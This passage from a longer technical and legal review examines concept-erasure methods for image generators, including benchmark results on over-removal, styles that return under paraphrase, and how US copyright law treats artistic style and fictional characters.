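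Whole layers are also coarse units, since each affects many concepts. Kumar and colleagues disabled much smaller units in FLUX, called sparse features. Their better results on styles suggest that smaller units help, but the effect of disabling the features that respond to an artist's name still depends on which of those features other artists share.

### What disappears along with the target

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a test with more than 100 concepts that are likely to be entangled. It covers four kinds of relationship: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of the same broader class (goldfish and guppy), and things that people mention together (sun and moon). They used five methods to erase one concept from each group in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For every concept, they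 generated 10 pictures from each of at least 10 prompts and used an automatic classifier to identify what the pictures showed.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognised the concept in the prompt. A good eraser has low percentages for target concepts and high percentages for their neighbours.

| Method | Erased objects | Similar objects | Erased artists | Similar artists |
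|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 87 | 85 | 72 | 69 |
| UCE | 42 | 83 | 21 | 61 |
| ESD | 25 | 66 | 15 | 40 |
| MACE | 16 | 66 | 20 | 49 |
| AdvUnlearn | 9 | 64 | 15 | 27 |
| Receler | 8 | 65 | 9 | 23 |

AdvUnlearn and Receler both train against prompts designed to get around the erasure. They suppressed the targets most thoroughly and did the most damage to similar artists. Every method damaged similar artists more than similar objects. Receler lowered scores by 20 points for similar objects and 46 points for similar artists. After Amara and colleagues erased Degas, for instance, the models' imitations of Mary Cassatt changed noticeably in style.

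The classifier is a rough measure of style, since it recognised similar artists only 69% of the time before any editing. It may also make some of the same mistakes as Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the classifier is CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text half of a CLIP network as its encoder. Amara and colleagues therefore asked 11 people to compare 50 pairs of pictures of unerased concepts. People preferred the original model's pictures for quality and lack of distortion, even over those from UCE, the gentlest method in the table. The gap was smaller for how well the pictures matched their labels.

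EraseBench includes many animals and household objects. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose targets that people might ask a developer to remove: ten celebrities, ten artists, ten fictional characters and three kinds of unsafe content, including nudity. They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a language model to write about 10,000 varied prompts per target because real users rarely type just "a photo of Mickey Mouse". To measure side effects, they took the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to each target and counted how often the edited model could still draw them.

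Two of the seven methods show the range. The figures are percentages of pictures.

| Category | Target appears: original | UCE | Receler | Neighbours appear: original | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 63 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 48 | 37 | 23 |
| Artists' styles | 64 | 36 | 4 | 70 | 70 | 34 |
| Characters | 68 | 3 | 3 | 58 | 50 | 37 |
| Unsafe content | 65 | 60 | 27 | 61 | 57 | 33 |

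On styles, UCE preserved the neighbours but removed less than half of the target. Receler removed nearly all of the target but also half of the neighbours. Unsafe content was the hardest category for almost every method, which Moon, Lee and colleagues attribute to the wide range of words associated with it. Their detector for styles and characters is right only a little over 80% of the time, so small differences between methods are unreliable, but the differences between UCE and Receler are large.

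Moon, Lee and colleagues also ranked the methods on nine measures. UCE had the best average rank even though it came sixth out of seven at removing the target. A developer who chose by overall rank would get a method that barely reduces unsafe content. The more recent *eval-unlearn* (2026) provides a shared test pipeline with nine measures and a public leaderboard, but any single score from it could be misleading in the same way.

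Their case study of Pikachu, the yellow Pokémon character, shows how erasing one concept can damage related ones. The original model drew a banana in 8 out of 10 attempts. After Pikachu was erased, the model edited with ESD drew one twice and the Receler model once, while the MACE model drew bananas in the wrong colour. With Receler, the number of yellow birds also fell from ten to one. Ten pictures per word is a small sample, but the pattern fits the idea that erasing Pikachu, which has an owner, also removed some of the models' ability to draw yellow, which does not.

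### Kinds of car and kinds of cat

Besides removing neighbouring concepts (over-removal), the same methods leave much of the target in place. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found this in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* when they tested whether erasing a concept also erases everything that falls under it. They combined 79 everyday objects from 11 broad classes, such as vehicles and food, with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". They then generated four images per prompt with each of six erasure methods.

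Erasing a broad class mostly failed. After the methods erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle in 92% to 95% of pictures, compared with 96% in the unedited model. The methods did somewhat better on kitchen objects, which still appeared in 59% to 66% of pictures.

Across the whole test, erasure reduced the share of pictures showing the target and its variants from 93% to between 23% and 34%. Accuracy on everything else fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, and it fell most for the concepts closest to the target. In one example, models still drew red birds after "bird" was erased with any of the methods shown. In another, erasing "blue couch" also stopped them from drawing a blue chair.

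Saha and colleagues also found that erasure can make a model apply adjectives to the wrong object more often. Given a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant, a model with "couch" erased may draw blue plants. Such mistakes appeared in 35% of the original model's pictures and in 52% to 61% after erasure. Maps of the cross-attention weights suggest how this happens. In a picture of a wooden bench and a bird, the weights for "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird once the bench was gone. Erasing a concept can therefore spoil objects that don't resemble it but are mentioned in the same prompt.

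The test covers only objects, but the failure on broad classes probably matters for legal requests too. If erasing "vehicle" leaves cars, erasing "Marvel characters" may well leave Spider-Man, and a developer would have to list the characters one by one. Erasing the variants of an object one after another worked better than erasing them all at once, and in some cases erasing all 63 variants at once still left the object.

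The two tests also have different criteria for a good result. Amara and colleagues want a model to still generate tigers after "cat" is erased, even though tigers are zoologically cats, while Saha and colleagues want it to stop generating red cars after "car" is erased. Both goals are sensible, but in the model "tiger" and "red car" are each just a concept close to the target, so somebody has to decide whether to erase them with it. When the target is a character or an artist, that decision is partly legal.

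### Protecting the neighbours

Amara and colleagues tried to protect the neighbours of an erased concept by adding them to the list of concepts to preserve. They erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the list one at a time. Images of tigers improved, though not to their original quality, and cats gradually reappeared. The two-dimensional example in the previous section shows the same compromise between preserving neighbours and erasing the target. Choosing a more specific anchor, such as Post-Impressionism for Van Gogh, did not reliably help either. Erasing several names for the same thing together did reduce distortions in neighbouring concepts.

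Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, went further and built the neighbours into the edit itself. Their method, NLCE, searches a large pool of Wikipedia titles for things similar to the target, discards obscure and abstract ones, and keeps those that CLIP considers visually closest. It then multiplies the key and value matrices by

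$$P_c = I - \beta P_F + \gamma P_N P_F$$

where $P_F$ and $P_N$ are weighted versions of the projections in CASE, for the target and its neighbours, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strengths. The first two terms subtract the target. The last one puts back whatever part of it also lies along the neighbours' directions. Two further stages look for places in the unfinished picture where the target still draws attention, weaken that attention, and set the features there to zero.

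Shi and colleagues tested this on closely related flowers and dog breeds in Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they erased ten breeds at once with their method, an image classifier still recognised the other breeds in 92% of pictures, compared with 10% for UCE and 78% for GLoCE, which confines its edit to the region where the target appears. However, the classifier also still recognised the erased breeds in 27% of pictures, compared with 4% for UCE and 78% for GLoCE. GLoCE had therefore preserved the other breeds largely by not erasing much.

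The gains were smaller for single breeds. NLCE and its best rival both erased the bluetick, a hound, completely, but NLCE kept 76% of the other breeds and the rival kept 73%. Oddly, NLCE preserved neighbouring breeds better when erasing ten breeds than when erasing one. This is probably because, with several targets, it first checks whether the prompt mentions one of them or something very similar, and applies only the edits it needs. Some of the 92% may therefore come from an accurate prompt check that leaves the model unedited for most other breeds.

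On pictures of two celebrities together, NLCE removed the target almost every time and kept the other person in 93% to 97% of cases. Two existing methods did about as well, so NLCE had little room to improve on them. For artists' styles, Shi and colleagues report a good balance between removing Van Gogh or McKernan and keeping other artists. However, they left styles out of their stage-by-stage analysis because, in their view, style lacks a clear location in a picture and a clear structure of neighbours, both of which NLCE is designed to use.

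NLCE selects neighbours automatically. For the bluetick, it selected mainly other dogs, but also Huckleberry Hound, a cartoon character. NLCE can therefore protect other companies' characters, much as SELECT did.

### A defect or a shared feature

Some of this damage clearly comes from the methods. In the benchmark by Moon, Lee and colleagues, UCE and Receler both cut fictional characters to about 3% of pictures in the same model, yet UCE kept 50% of the neighbours and Receler 37%. If the model's structure alone determined the damage, both methods would have kept the same share. There is also no good reason why removing Pikachu should stop a model from drawing a banana. NLCE's results on dogs and flowers are more evidence that better engineering can recover a lot of what the earlier methods lost.

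The damage to artists' styles is harder to attribute to the erasure methods, because all five methods in EraseBench damaged similar artists' styles more than similar objects, although they work in quite different ways. Painters learn from each other and share subjects, colours and brushwork, so an accurate representation of Degas's style must overlap a good deal with one of Cassatt's. Wang and colleagues' condition for separating concepts, that the visible effects of one must not depend on the other, can therefore fail for artists even before a model is trained. Shared features also seem to explain why the cat returned in Amara and colleagues' experiment, since preserving everything that cats have in common with tigers preserves most of the features needed to draw a cat.

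Both explanations are probably right for different targets. Better methods should keep reducing the damage to other concepts when a model erases faces, characters and objects, which have distinctive features to remove. Some damage seems unavoidable when erasing an artist's style, unless the developer accepts a weaker erasure. This judgement is based on tests of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 and may not hold for newer generators.

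Even if a model separated a concept cleanly from others, that would not show that the concept matches a legal category. When Shi and colleagues erased a flower called alpine sea holly, the new pictures looked much like the old ones, but the classifier labelled them as Mexican aster, clematis or oxeye daisy, which counts as a success in their test. A court comparing a picture with a protected work would look at the resemblance, not the classifier's label. Van Gogh is a regular target in these experiments. A model could separate him perfectly from Cézanne, and a developer could erase him without affecting other artists, but his paintings are out of copyright and the law doesn't require anyone to remove them.

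## Artistic style

US copyright law does not require anyone to remove Kelly McKernan's style from a model, although McKernan is a working artist with copyrights in individual paintings. When researchers erase a style to address copyright concerns, they usually remove something that the law lets anyone use. Style still matters in court, as it does in the artists' case against the image companies.

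### Style in copyright law

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas and methods from protection but does not mention style. In its 2025 report on generative AI training, the US Copyright Office took the usual view that copyright does not protect style as such. Another painter or someone using an image generator may therefore work in McKernan's style, as long as the result does not copy a particular McKernan painting.

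A shared style can strengthen a claim that someone copied a particular picture, but it isn't enough for a claim by itself. The standard example is Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures, which a federal court in New York decided in 1987. Saul Steinberg had drawn a famous cover for The New Yorker showing the world as a Manhattanite might see it, with a few city blocks in detail and everything beyond the Hudson River reduced to narrow bands. The poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* used the same scheme, but looked east. The court held that anyone could use the idea of a map showing a New Yorker's short-sighted view of the world. It still found infringement because the poster also shared the details of particular buildings, the lettering and Steinberg's sketchy, whimsical style of drawing. The court called style "one ingredient" of expression.

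Stability AI relied on the same distinction in October 2026, in a suit over about 104,000 car photographs. Their owner, EVOX Productions, says the photographs were in Stable Diffusion's training data. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability argues that EVOX, in its claim over the model's outputs, is trying to protect a photographic "look" of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The court has not yet ruled on this.

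### The artists' case

The artists who sued Stability AI in 2023 have based most of their case on the copying of pictures. By 2024 the ten plaintiffs, including McKernan and the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, were also suing Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. They allege that the companies used their works as training images and that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures "in the style" of those works. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main copyright claims go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*).

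The artists claim that copying the pictures for training infringed copyright. They also claim that the finished model is itself an infringing copy, so anyone who distributes it also distributes their works. JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, reports that Orrick found these theories about the model plausible, but that they depend on whether the model contains the protected works in some form. The artists further claim that Stability induced its users to infringe, citing its chief executive's statement that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. Orrick had to accept the artists' allegations as true at this stage, so these findings do not decide who is right.

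Midjourney's chief executive posted a list of 4,700 artists on the chat platform Discord, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. Loeb & Loeb (2024), a law firm, explains that the artists suing Midjourney presented this as a list of styles the product could reproduce and argued that customers might think the artists had endorsed it. They also claimed infringement of their trade dress, a distinctive look that buyers associate with a single source. This claim is the nearest thing in the case to a right in a style, but it comes from trademark law and usually depends on whether customers are likely to be confused. Midjourney complained that the artists had not defined their trade dress clearly enough. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Clarification or Reconsideration* (2024), Judge Orrick replied that Midjourney could find out each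 artist's "concrete elements" in discovery and then challenge the claim at summary judgment, where a judge can decide a claim without a trial.

That challenge is still some way off. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives 29 September 2027 as the new hearing date, with no trial date set. The copyright claims against all four companies and the trademark-law claims against Midjourney are still pending. The judge has left fair use to be decided on the evidence.

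Style could matter most in fair use. The artists' supporters argue that harm to the market for the original should include market dilution. They say a model trained on an illustrator's pictures can flood the market with cheap work of the same kind, and that this should count against the developer even if no output copies anything. The Copyright Office accepted the argument in its 2025 report, while admitting that it was uncharted territory. Two federal judges in California split over it that June in cases about books. Vince Chhabria thought that dilution would often defeat a fair use defence, although he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had brought no real evidence of it. William Alsup rejected the argument, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, sided with Alsup in a brief arguing that copyright exists to inhibit infringement,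 not creative competition.

If courts accept the market dilution theory, style would have some legal weight, but no one would gain a right in it, because the unlawful act would still be copying pictures for training. A developer who suppresses artists' styles might then be able to argue that the model does less harm to those artists' market. I expect suppression to reduce the harm only modestly, since illustrators also compete with generated pictures that don't imitate anyone.

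Erasure does less to address the other claims. If training on the pictures infringed copyright, erasing a name afterwards doesn't undo the infringement. If the model contains copies, suppression may leave them there. Midjourney could probably do more about the endorsement claim by taking down its list.

### Asking people whether the style is gone

Gandikota and colleagues tested whether Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) removes the styles of contemporary artists well enough to convince people. They call these styles "copyrighted" in their abstract, but US copyright law does not protect style. They report that they did not see the original model directly copying any particular work by these artists, so they were trying to remove only style.

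The study used art by McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng, and from the Japanese series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Participants saw five real works from one of these sources next to a sixth picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. The sixth picture could be real, generated, or the work of a similar human artist, such as Kirbi Fagan for McKernan. Thirteen people took part and gave about 170 ratings each.

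Real works by the artist received an average rating of only 3.85, so people were unsure even about these. The unedited model's imitations received 3.21 and works by similar human artists 3.16, a difference within the margins of error. After erasure with ESD, the rating for imitations fell to 1.12. Two methods that steer the model away from a style during generation, without changing its parameters, lowered it only to 2.00 and 2.22. ESD also did less damage to the styles of other artists. Imitations of an artist still received 2.92 after ESD had erased a different artist's style.

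This is good evidence that ESD works when the prompt names the artist, though a study with 13 people and five test cases is too small to show much about artists in general. The low rating also shows how far the method goes beyond what the law requires. Fagan and the other similar artists can lawfully paint as they do, and their pictures scored about 3, so a developer who wanted to hold a model to the standard for human painters could stop at that score. Some of the drop to 1.12 may be unrelated to style, because a picture that looks wrong for any reason would get a low rating.

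### Measuring the change with LPIPS

User studies are slow, so researchers more often use an automatic score. A common one is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018 to measure how different two pictures look to people. The program feeds both pictures into a network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's activations, layer by layer and position by position:

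$$d(x, x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \lVert w_l \odot (y^l_{hw} - y'^l_{hw}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two pictures, $y^l_{hw}$ and $y'^l_{hw}$ are their activations at one position in layer $l$, scaled to length one, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of that layer's grid. The weights $w_l$ set how much each feature counts, and the researchers fitted them to people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looked more like the original. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Identical pictures have a distance of zero.

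In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the erasure of Van Gogh and McKernan from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used LPIPS to measure how much the edited model's pictures differed from the original model's, with 20 prompts for each of ten artists. They then subtracted the change in the other artists' pictures from the change in the erased artist's, so a higher score is better.

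Their own method, RECE, starts from the closed-form edit UCE and looks for a way around it. If $W^{\text{old}}_i$ and $W^{\text{new}}_i$ are the key and value matrices before and after the edit, and $c$ is the target's text vector, RECE finds the vector $c'$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W^{\text{new}}_i c' - W^{\text{old}}_i c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c' \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when $c'$ makes the edited model respond as the original did to the artist's name. The second term keeps $c'$ short, so erasing it does less damage to everything else. RECE then erases $c'$ as well, and the whole process takes about three seconds.

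The earlier two-dimensional example shows why such a vector can exist. After the edit that preserved the neighbour, the target's vector $(1, 0)$ gave the anchor's output, as intended. But the edit also moved the target's old output, $(1, 0)$, to a different input, $(0.25, 0.75)$. Users type words and can't enter arbitrary vectors, so this matters only if some prompt produces a vector close enough to $c'$.

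| Method | Van Gogh: change to target | Van Gogh: change to others | McKernan: change to target | McKernan: change to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| UCE | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| RECE | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

RECE had the largest difference for both artists, 0.23 for Van Gogh and 0.25 for McKernan. ESD changed the targets most, but it also changed the other artists much more than UCE or RECE did. UCE had the second-largest difference for both artists, but Gong and colleagues found that an automated attack could still make the UCE model produce Van Gogh's style, starting from a prompt about a starry night over a quiet town.

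The problem with this test for copyright purposes is that LPIPS measures the distance between the edited model's picture and the original model's picture, without comparing either to McKernan's paintings. If the original model answered a prompt with a loose imitation of McKernan and the edited model answered it with a near-copy of an actual McKernan painting, the distance could be large, and the test would count that as a success. I doubt this happens often, but we couldn't tell from the score if it did.

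### Styles that return under paraphrase

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, asked whether an erased concept comes back when a prompt describes it without naming it. In one example, they erased "Van Gogh style" with a method called SPM, but the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced a picture in his style.

To test this more widely, they erased 18 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 11 methods. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote prompts that did not name it, and the researchers kept those that nevertheless brought it up in the original model. One such prompt asked for a lone oak reaching into a swirling starry night of orange and yellow. These are ordinary sentences that a user might type without trying to get around anything. The score for a prompt $p$ is

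$$M_2 = \lambda \cos\big(E(f(p)),\, E(f_C(p))\big)$$

where $f(p)$ is the original model's picture, $f_C(p)$ is the edited model's, and $E$ turns a picture into a vector. The cosine is close to 1 when the two pictures are similar. The factor $\lambda$ is zero if automatic checks find the erased concept in the new picture, and one otherwise. An average near zero therefore means that the concept came back almost every time.

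When the prompt named the artist, every method did well, averaging between 0.93 and 0.98 on a similar score that compares descriptions of the pictures. When the prompt used a paraphrase instead, the results were much worse. The last column gives the average for Pikachu, Iron Man, Homer Simpson and the Starbucks logo, which Fuchi and Takagi categorize as copyrighted content.

| Method | Van Gogh | Monet | Hokusai | Rutkowski | All four styles | Copyrighted content |
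|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| MACE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| UCE | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Receler | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

Across all 11 methods, styles averaged between 0.18 and 0.58, and copyrighted content between 0.43 and 0.69. The 0.58 came from SDD, a method that ruined the model's other pictures, so the best realistic result for styles is 0.41. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that styles are easy to recover by rephrasing. They suggest that characters are harder to describe indirectly, and that descriptions of them produce more varied pictures, which often don't match the intended character.

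ESD scored zero on three of the four artists, so its average for styles comes entirely from the fourth, Rutkowski. Rutkowski's scores were higher than the averages for characters. The finding that styles return more easily than characters therefore depends on the other three, all famous painters who have been dead for a century or more.

Rutkowski may be different for a few reasons. Fuchi and Takagi had to write his prompts by hand, and these may have been weaker triggers than the ones GPT-4o wrote. He also has no single picture as famous as *The Starry Night* whose subject could call up his style. Or the automatic checks may be worse at recognising his style, in which case it came back unnoticed. The answer would matter to Rutkowski, but I can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

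The score can also mislead as a measure of legal safety, because a model scores higher when it keeps everything in the original picture except the erased style. If the original picture closely copied the composition of a painting in copyright, an edited version with the same composition and different brushwork could score well but might still infringe.

### Whose styles the tests erase

Van Gogh is one of several regular targets whose paintings are out of copyright. Monet, Manet, Renoir and Cézanne all died at least a century ago, and erasure tests also use Rembrandt, Caravaggio and Hokusai. Even a perfect copy of one of their works would not normally infringe copyright. A method that erases Monet therefore removes a style that anyone may use, and perhaps also paintings that anyone may copy.

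Many works by Picasso, Warhol and Lichtenstein, by contrast, are still in copyright. The three artists died in 1973, 1987 and 1997, and all are in the benchmark by Moon, Lee and colleagues described in the previous section. Picasso's copyrights last until the end of 2043 in the European Union, but in the United States the works he published before 1931 are already free to use. Erasing "Picasso" as a single concept therefore covers both works that are in copyright and works that are not.

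Testing on the old masters is a sensible way to compare erasure algorithms, because image models imitate them well and both people and classifiers recognise them, so it is easy to see whether an erasure has worked. But the average results are therefore weak evidence of how well erasure works for the people who have asked for protection. The only evidence on living artists in the three tests above is a small user study, an LPIPS test on McKernan and a handful of handwritten prompts for Rutkowski.

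McKernan and Rutkowski are awkward test cases for copyright. In the 2024 complaint, the claim that Stability infringed by training on pictures covered only artists whose works in the training data were registered before the suit began. Neither was in that group, but Rutkowski was one of the artists suing over Midjourney's list of names.

### Measuring style itself

Somepalli and colleagues (2024) tried to measure style directly in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. They trained a network to produce vectors called Contrastive Style Descriptors, using about half a million pictures with nearly 4,000 style labels taken from captions. Training pulled the vectors of pictures that share a label together and pushed the others apart, so two pictures with different subjects but similar brushwork and colours should have similar vectors. Unlike the LPIPS test, this method lets a researcher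 compare a generated picture with an artist's actual works.

*Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Moayeri et al., 2024) presents ArtSavant, a tool designed with legal arguments in mind. A law professor co-wrote the paper. ArtSavant defines a style as a combination of features that recurs across an artist's work, and it compares a set of generated pictures with the work of 372 artists in two ways. A neural classifier guesses the artist, and a second method describes each picture with simple tags and looks for combinations characteristic of one artist, which a judge or jury can read. With simple prompts, three popular image generators appeared to put only about 20% of the artists at risk of having their styles copied.

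These tools could help with the questions about style that do come up in court. A list of recurring features is quite close to the "concrete elements" of trade dress that Orrick wants the artists to spell out, and a count of convincing imitations could support an argument about market dilution. The tools are less useful for ordinary infringement. An entirely original composition can get a high style score, so finding a copy would require a separate comparison with individual works.

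### The lines that companies draw

Companies have set their own rules, which follow neither copyright nor the research benchmarks. OpenAI designed DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator, to decline requests for the style of a living artist. It announced a similar refusal when it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025. That month, users shared many pictures on social media in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted broader studio styles.

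Under that rule, a user could ask for a picture in Warhol's style but not McKernan's, even though both styles are equally free to use and most of Warhol's works are still in copyright. The exception for studios is also hard to apply. Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Ghibli and directed many of its best-known films, was alive, so whether a request counted as his style or the studio's could depend on which name the user typed. The rule makes more sense as a courtesy to people who can be upset or lose work than as an attempt to follow copyright.

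A block on artists' names can be easy to get around once a model is public, as Stable Diffusion shows. When Stability released version 2.0 in November 2022, users complained that the artist Greg Rutkowski's name no longer had much effect in prompts. The company said it had not filtered out artists, and the likely cause was a new text encoder that had learned different associations. Users later trained a small add-on that restored the model's ability to imitate his style, although he had objected to such imitations.

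### A missing style and a remaining copy

If a developer erases McKernan's name from a model, users lose an easy way to make new pictures in a style that the law lets them use, but the model might still produce a near-copy of a McKernan painting from a prompt that doesn't name McKernan. This is more likely with ESD's version for styles, which acts mainly when the prompt names the artist.

A variant of ESD removes a single artwork while leaving the artist's style intact. After Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase *The Starry Night*, the model stopped reproducing that painting but could still paint in Van Gogh's style, and its versions of other famous paintings hardly changed. When they erased many paintings at once, the model's versions of other memorised paintings got worse, though images that were not artworks were mostly unaffected. This edit is much closer to what copyright protects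 than erasing an artist's name, and it would be more useful to an artist with a complaint about a particular picture.

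## Copyrighted characters and individual works

Copyright can protect a fictional character separately from any single picture of it. A new drawing of Spider-Man can therefore infringe even if no earlier drawing has the same pose, angle or background. Concept erasure suits characters better than styles in this respect, because the name "Spider-Man" at least refers to something with an owner. But the owner's rights cover particular features from particular works, and they leave room for parody, licensed uses and older versions whose copyright has expired.

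### When a character has its own copyright

Courts on the US west coast usually decide whether copyright protects a character by applying the test from DC Comics v. Towle, a 2015 decision by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Mark Towle built and sold full-size replicas of the Batmobile from the 1966 television series and the 1989 film. DC sued, and the court had to decide whether a car could be a protected character.

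In DC Comics v. Towle, the Ninth Circuit set three conditions for a character to be protected by copyright. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities. People must be able to recognise it as the same character wherever it appears. It must also be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression, which excludes stock figures such as a magician in ordinary magician's clothes. The court found that the Batmobile met these conditions. Its design had changed many times since the 1940s, but it remained a high-tech crime-fighting car with bat-like features.

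In 2025 the same court rejected a similar claim for Eleanor, the name that the *Gone in 60 Seconds* films give to a Mustang that thieves repeatedly try to steal. The claim failed partly because the films use the name for cars of different colours, models and states of repair. The test depends on how consistent the character is across many works, so a single frame can't settle the question.

### Which features, and from which work

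The court must then decide whether the accused picture is substantially similar to the protected material. In the Ninth Circuit this takes two steps. The first, the extrinsic test, sets aside ideas and stock elements and compares the specific expression that remains. In the second, the intrinsic test, the jury decides whether an ordinary person would find the works similar in overall concept and feel. The amount of similarity required depends on how many ways there are to express the idea. In Mattel v. MGA (2010), the court explained that there are countless ways to film an alien attack but only a limited number of ways to paint a red bouncy ball on a blank canvas, so a painting of the ball is protected only against nearly identical copies.

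Two cases about Superman show that a list of shared features does little to settle whether one character infringes the copyright in another. In 1940 a federal appeals court in New York found that Wonderman, a comic-book hero who stopped bullets and hid his costume under ordinary clothes, infringed Superman's copyright, even though his costume was red and Superman's was blue. In 1983 the same court found that *The Greatest American Hero*, a television comedy about a teacher with a red suit, a cape and similar powers, did not infringe. The teacher was clumsy, reluctant and bad at flying, and the court thought the overall impression was quite different. An image classifier that detects a cape and a flying man would have flagged both characters.

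The answer also depends on which earlier work the picture resembles. Mickey Mouse has appeared in films since 1928, and US copyright in films of that period lasts 95 years. Each film's copyright covers only what that film added.

| Features in a generated picture | Earlier film with those features | US copyright in that film |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white mouse in shorts, with bare hands | *Steamboat Willie* (1928) | Expired at the end of 2023 |
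| The same mouse with white gloves | *The Opry House* (1929) | Expired at the end of 2024 |
| Mickey in a red robe and a blue hat with stars | *Fantasia* (1940) | Lasts until the end of 2035 |

A starred hat on a human magician is a stock costume that nobody owns, but on Mickey Mouse it evokes *Fantasia*. Bogen and colleagues note more generally that copying a colour scheme may be a problem with one work and harmless with another. They add that a technique for suppressing pictures similar to one image of Mickey may not work for a different image of him, let alone for other Disney characters.

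### The Snoopy problem

Image models seldom reproduce a particular training picture. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tested this in 2023 by generating 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data. They found only about 100 near-copies, mostly of pictures that appeared at least 100 times. Deleting duplicate files is therefore a sensible precaution against copying an individual work. Characters present a separate difficulty, which law professor Matthew Sag called the "Snoopy problem" in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023).

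Removing duplicate images from the training data does much less to stop a model from reproducing a character like Snoopy than to stop it from reproducing a single image. Suppose a training set has 5,000 pictures of Snoopy, and 1,000 of those are the same comic panel. Deleting the duplicates leaves 4,001 pictures of him in many poses, on mugs, T-shirts, balloons and doghouses. Verma and colleagues found that models could imitate a person's likeness or an artist's style after training on only a few hundred pictures. They did not test characters, but if the numbers are at all similar, 4,001 pictures are more than enough for a model to imitate Snoopy.

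The variety of the pictures may even help the model learn Snoopy. The name "Snoopy" predicts the features that stay the same from picture to picture, such as the white body, the black ear and the big round nose, and training rewards the model for learning them. These features are also much of what makes him a protected character. In most of copyright law, learning a general pattern is safe because patterns tend to be unprotected ideas. Sag argues that this defence gets weaker as the protection gets more abstract. A model can draw an infringing Snoopy in a scene that Charles Schulz never drew, without having memorised any of his strips.

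### Characters that nobody asked for by name

In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), He, Huang and colleagues tested whether several image and video generators would produce protected characters that the prompt didn't name. They chose 50 popular characters and used two kinds of prompt. One described the character's appearance. The other was a short list of generic words, chosen partly because they often appear near the character's name in training captions. The words "videogame" and "plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario.

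He, Huang and colleagues then tried two defences. The first was prompt rewriting, in which a language model replaces the user's prompt with a safer one before the image generator receives it, as OpenAI's DALL-E 3 did. Rewriting alone wasn't enough, since the generator may respond to a description of Mario in the same way as it does to his name. The results were considerably better when they added a negative prompt, which lists things for the generator to avoid, such as the character's name and the words most associated with him.

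A negative prompt works by changing the starting point for guidance. In the notation of the earlier sections, with $c$ for the prompt, $n$ for the negative prompt and $w$ for the guidance strength, the generator uses the noise estimate

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n, t) + w\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n, t)\,]$$

Ordinarily $n$ is an empty prompt. If both prompts are "Mario", the bracket is zero and the generator still draws Mario, but without the usual amplification. If rewriting has changed the request to "a plumber in a video game", the bracket is the difference between that request and "Mario", and $w$ amplifies it. This helps explain why the two defences work better together.

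The developer still has to know which character to put in the negative prompt. He, Huang and colleagues also scored how well the image matched the rest of the user's request, because a system that returned only blank images would never reproduce a character. But both scores are automated, and neither shows whether a court would find a character that closely resembles Mario different enough.

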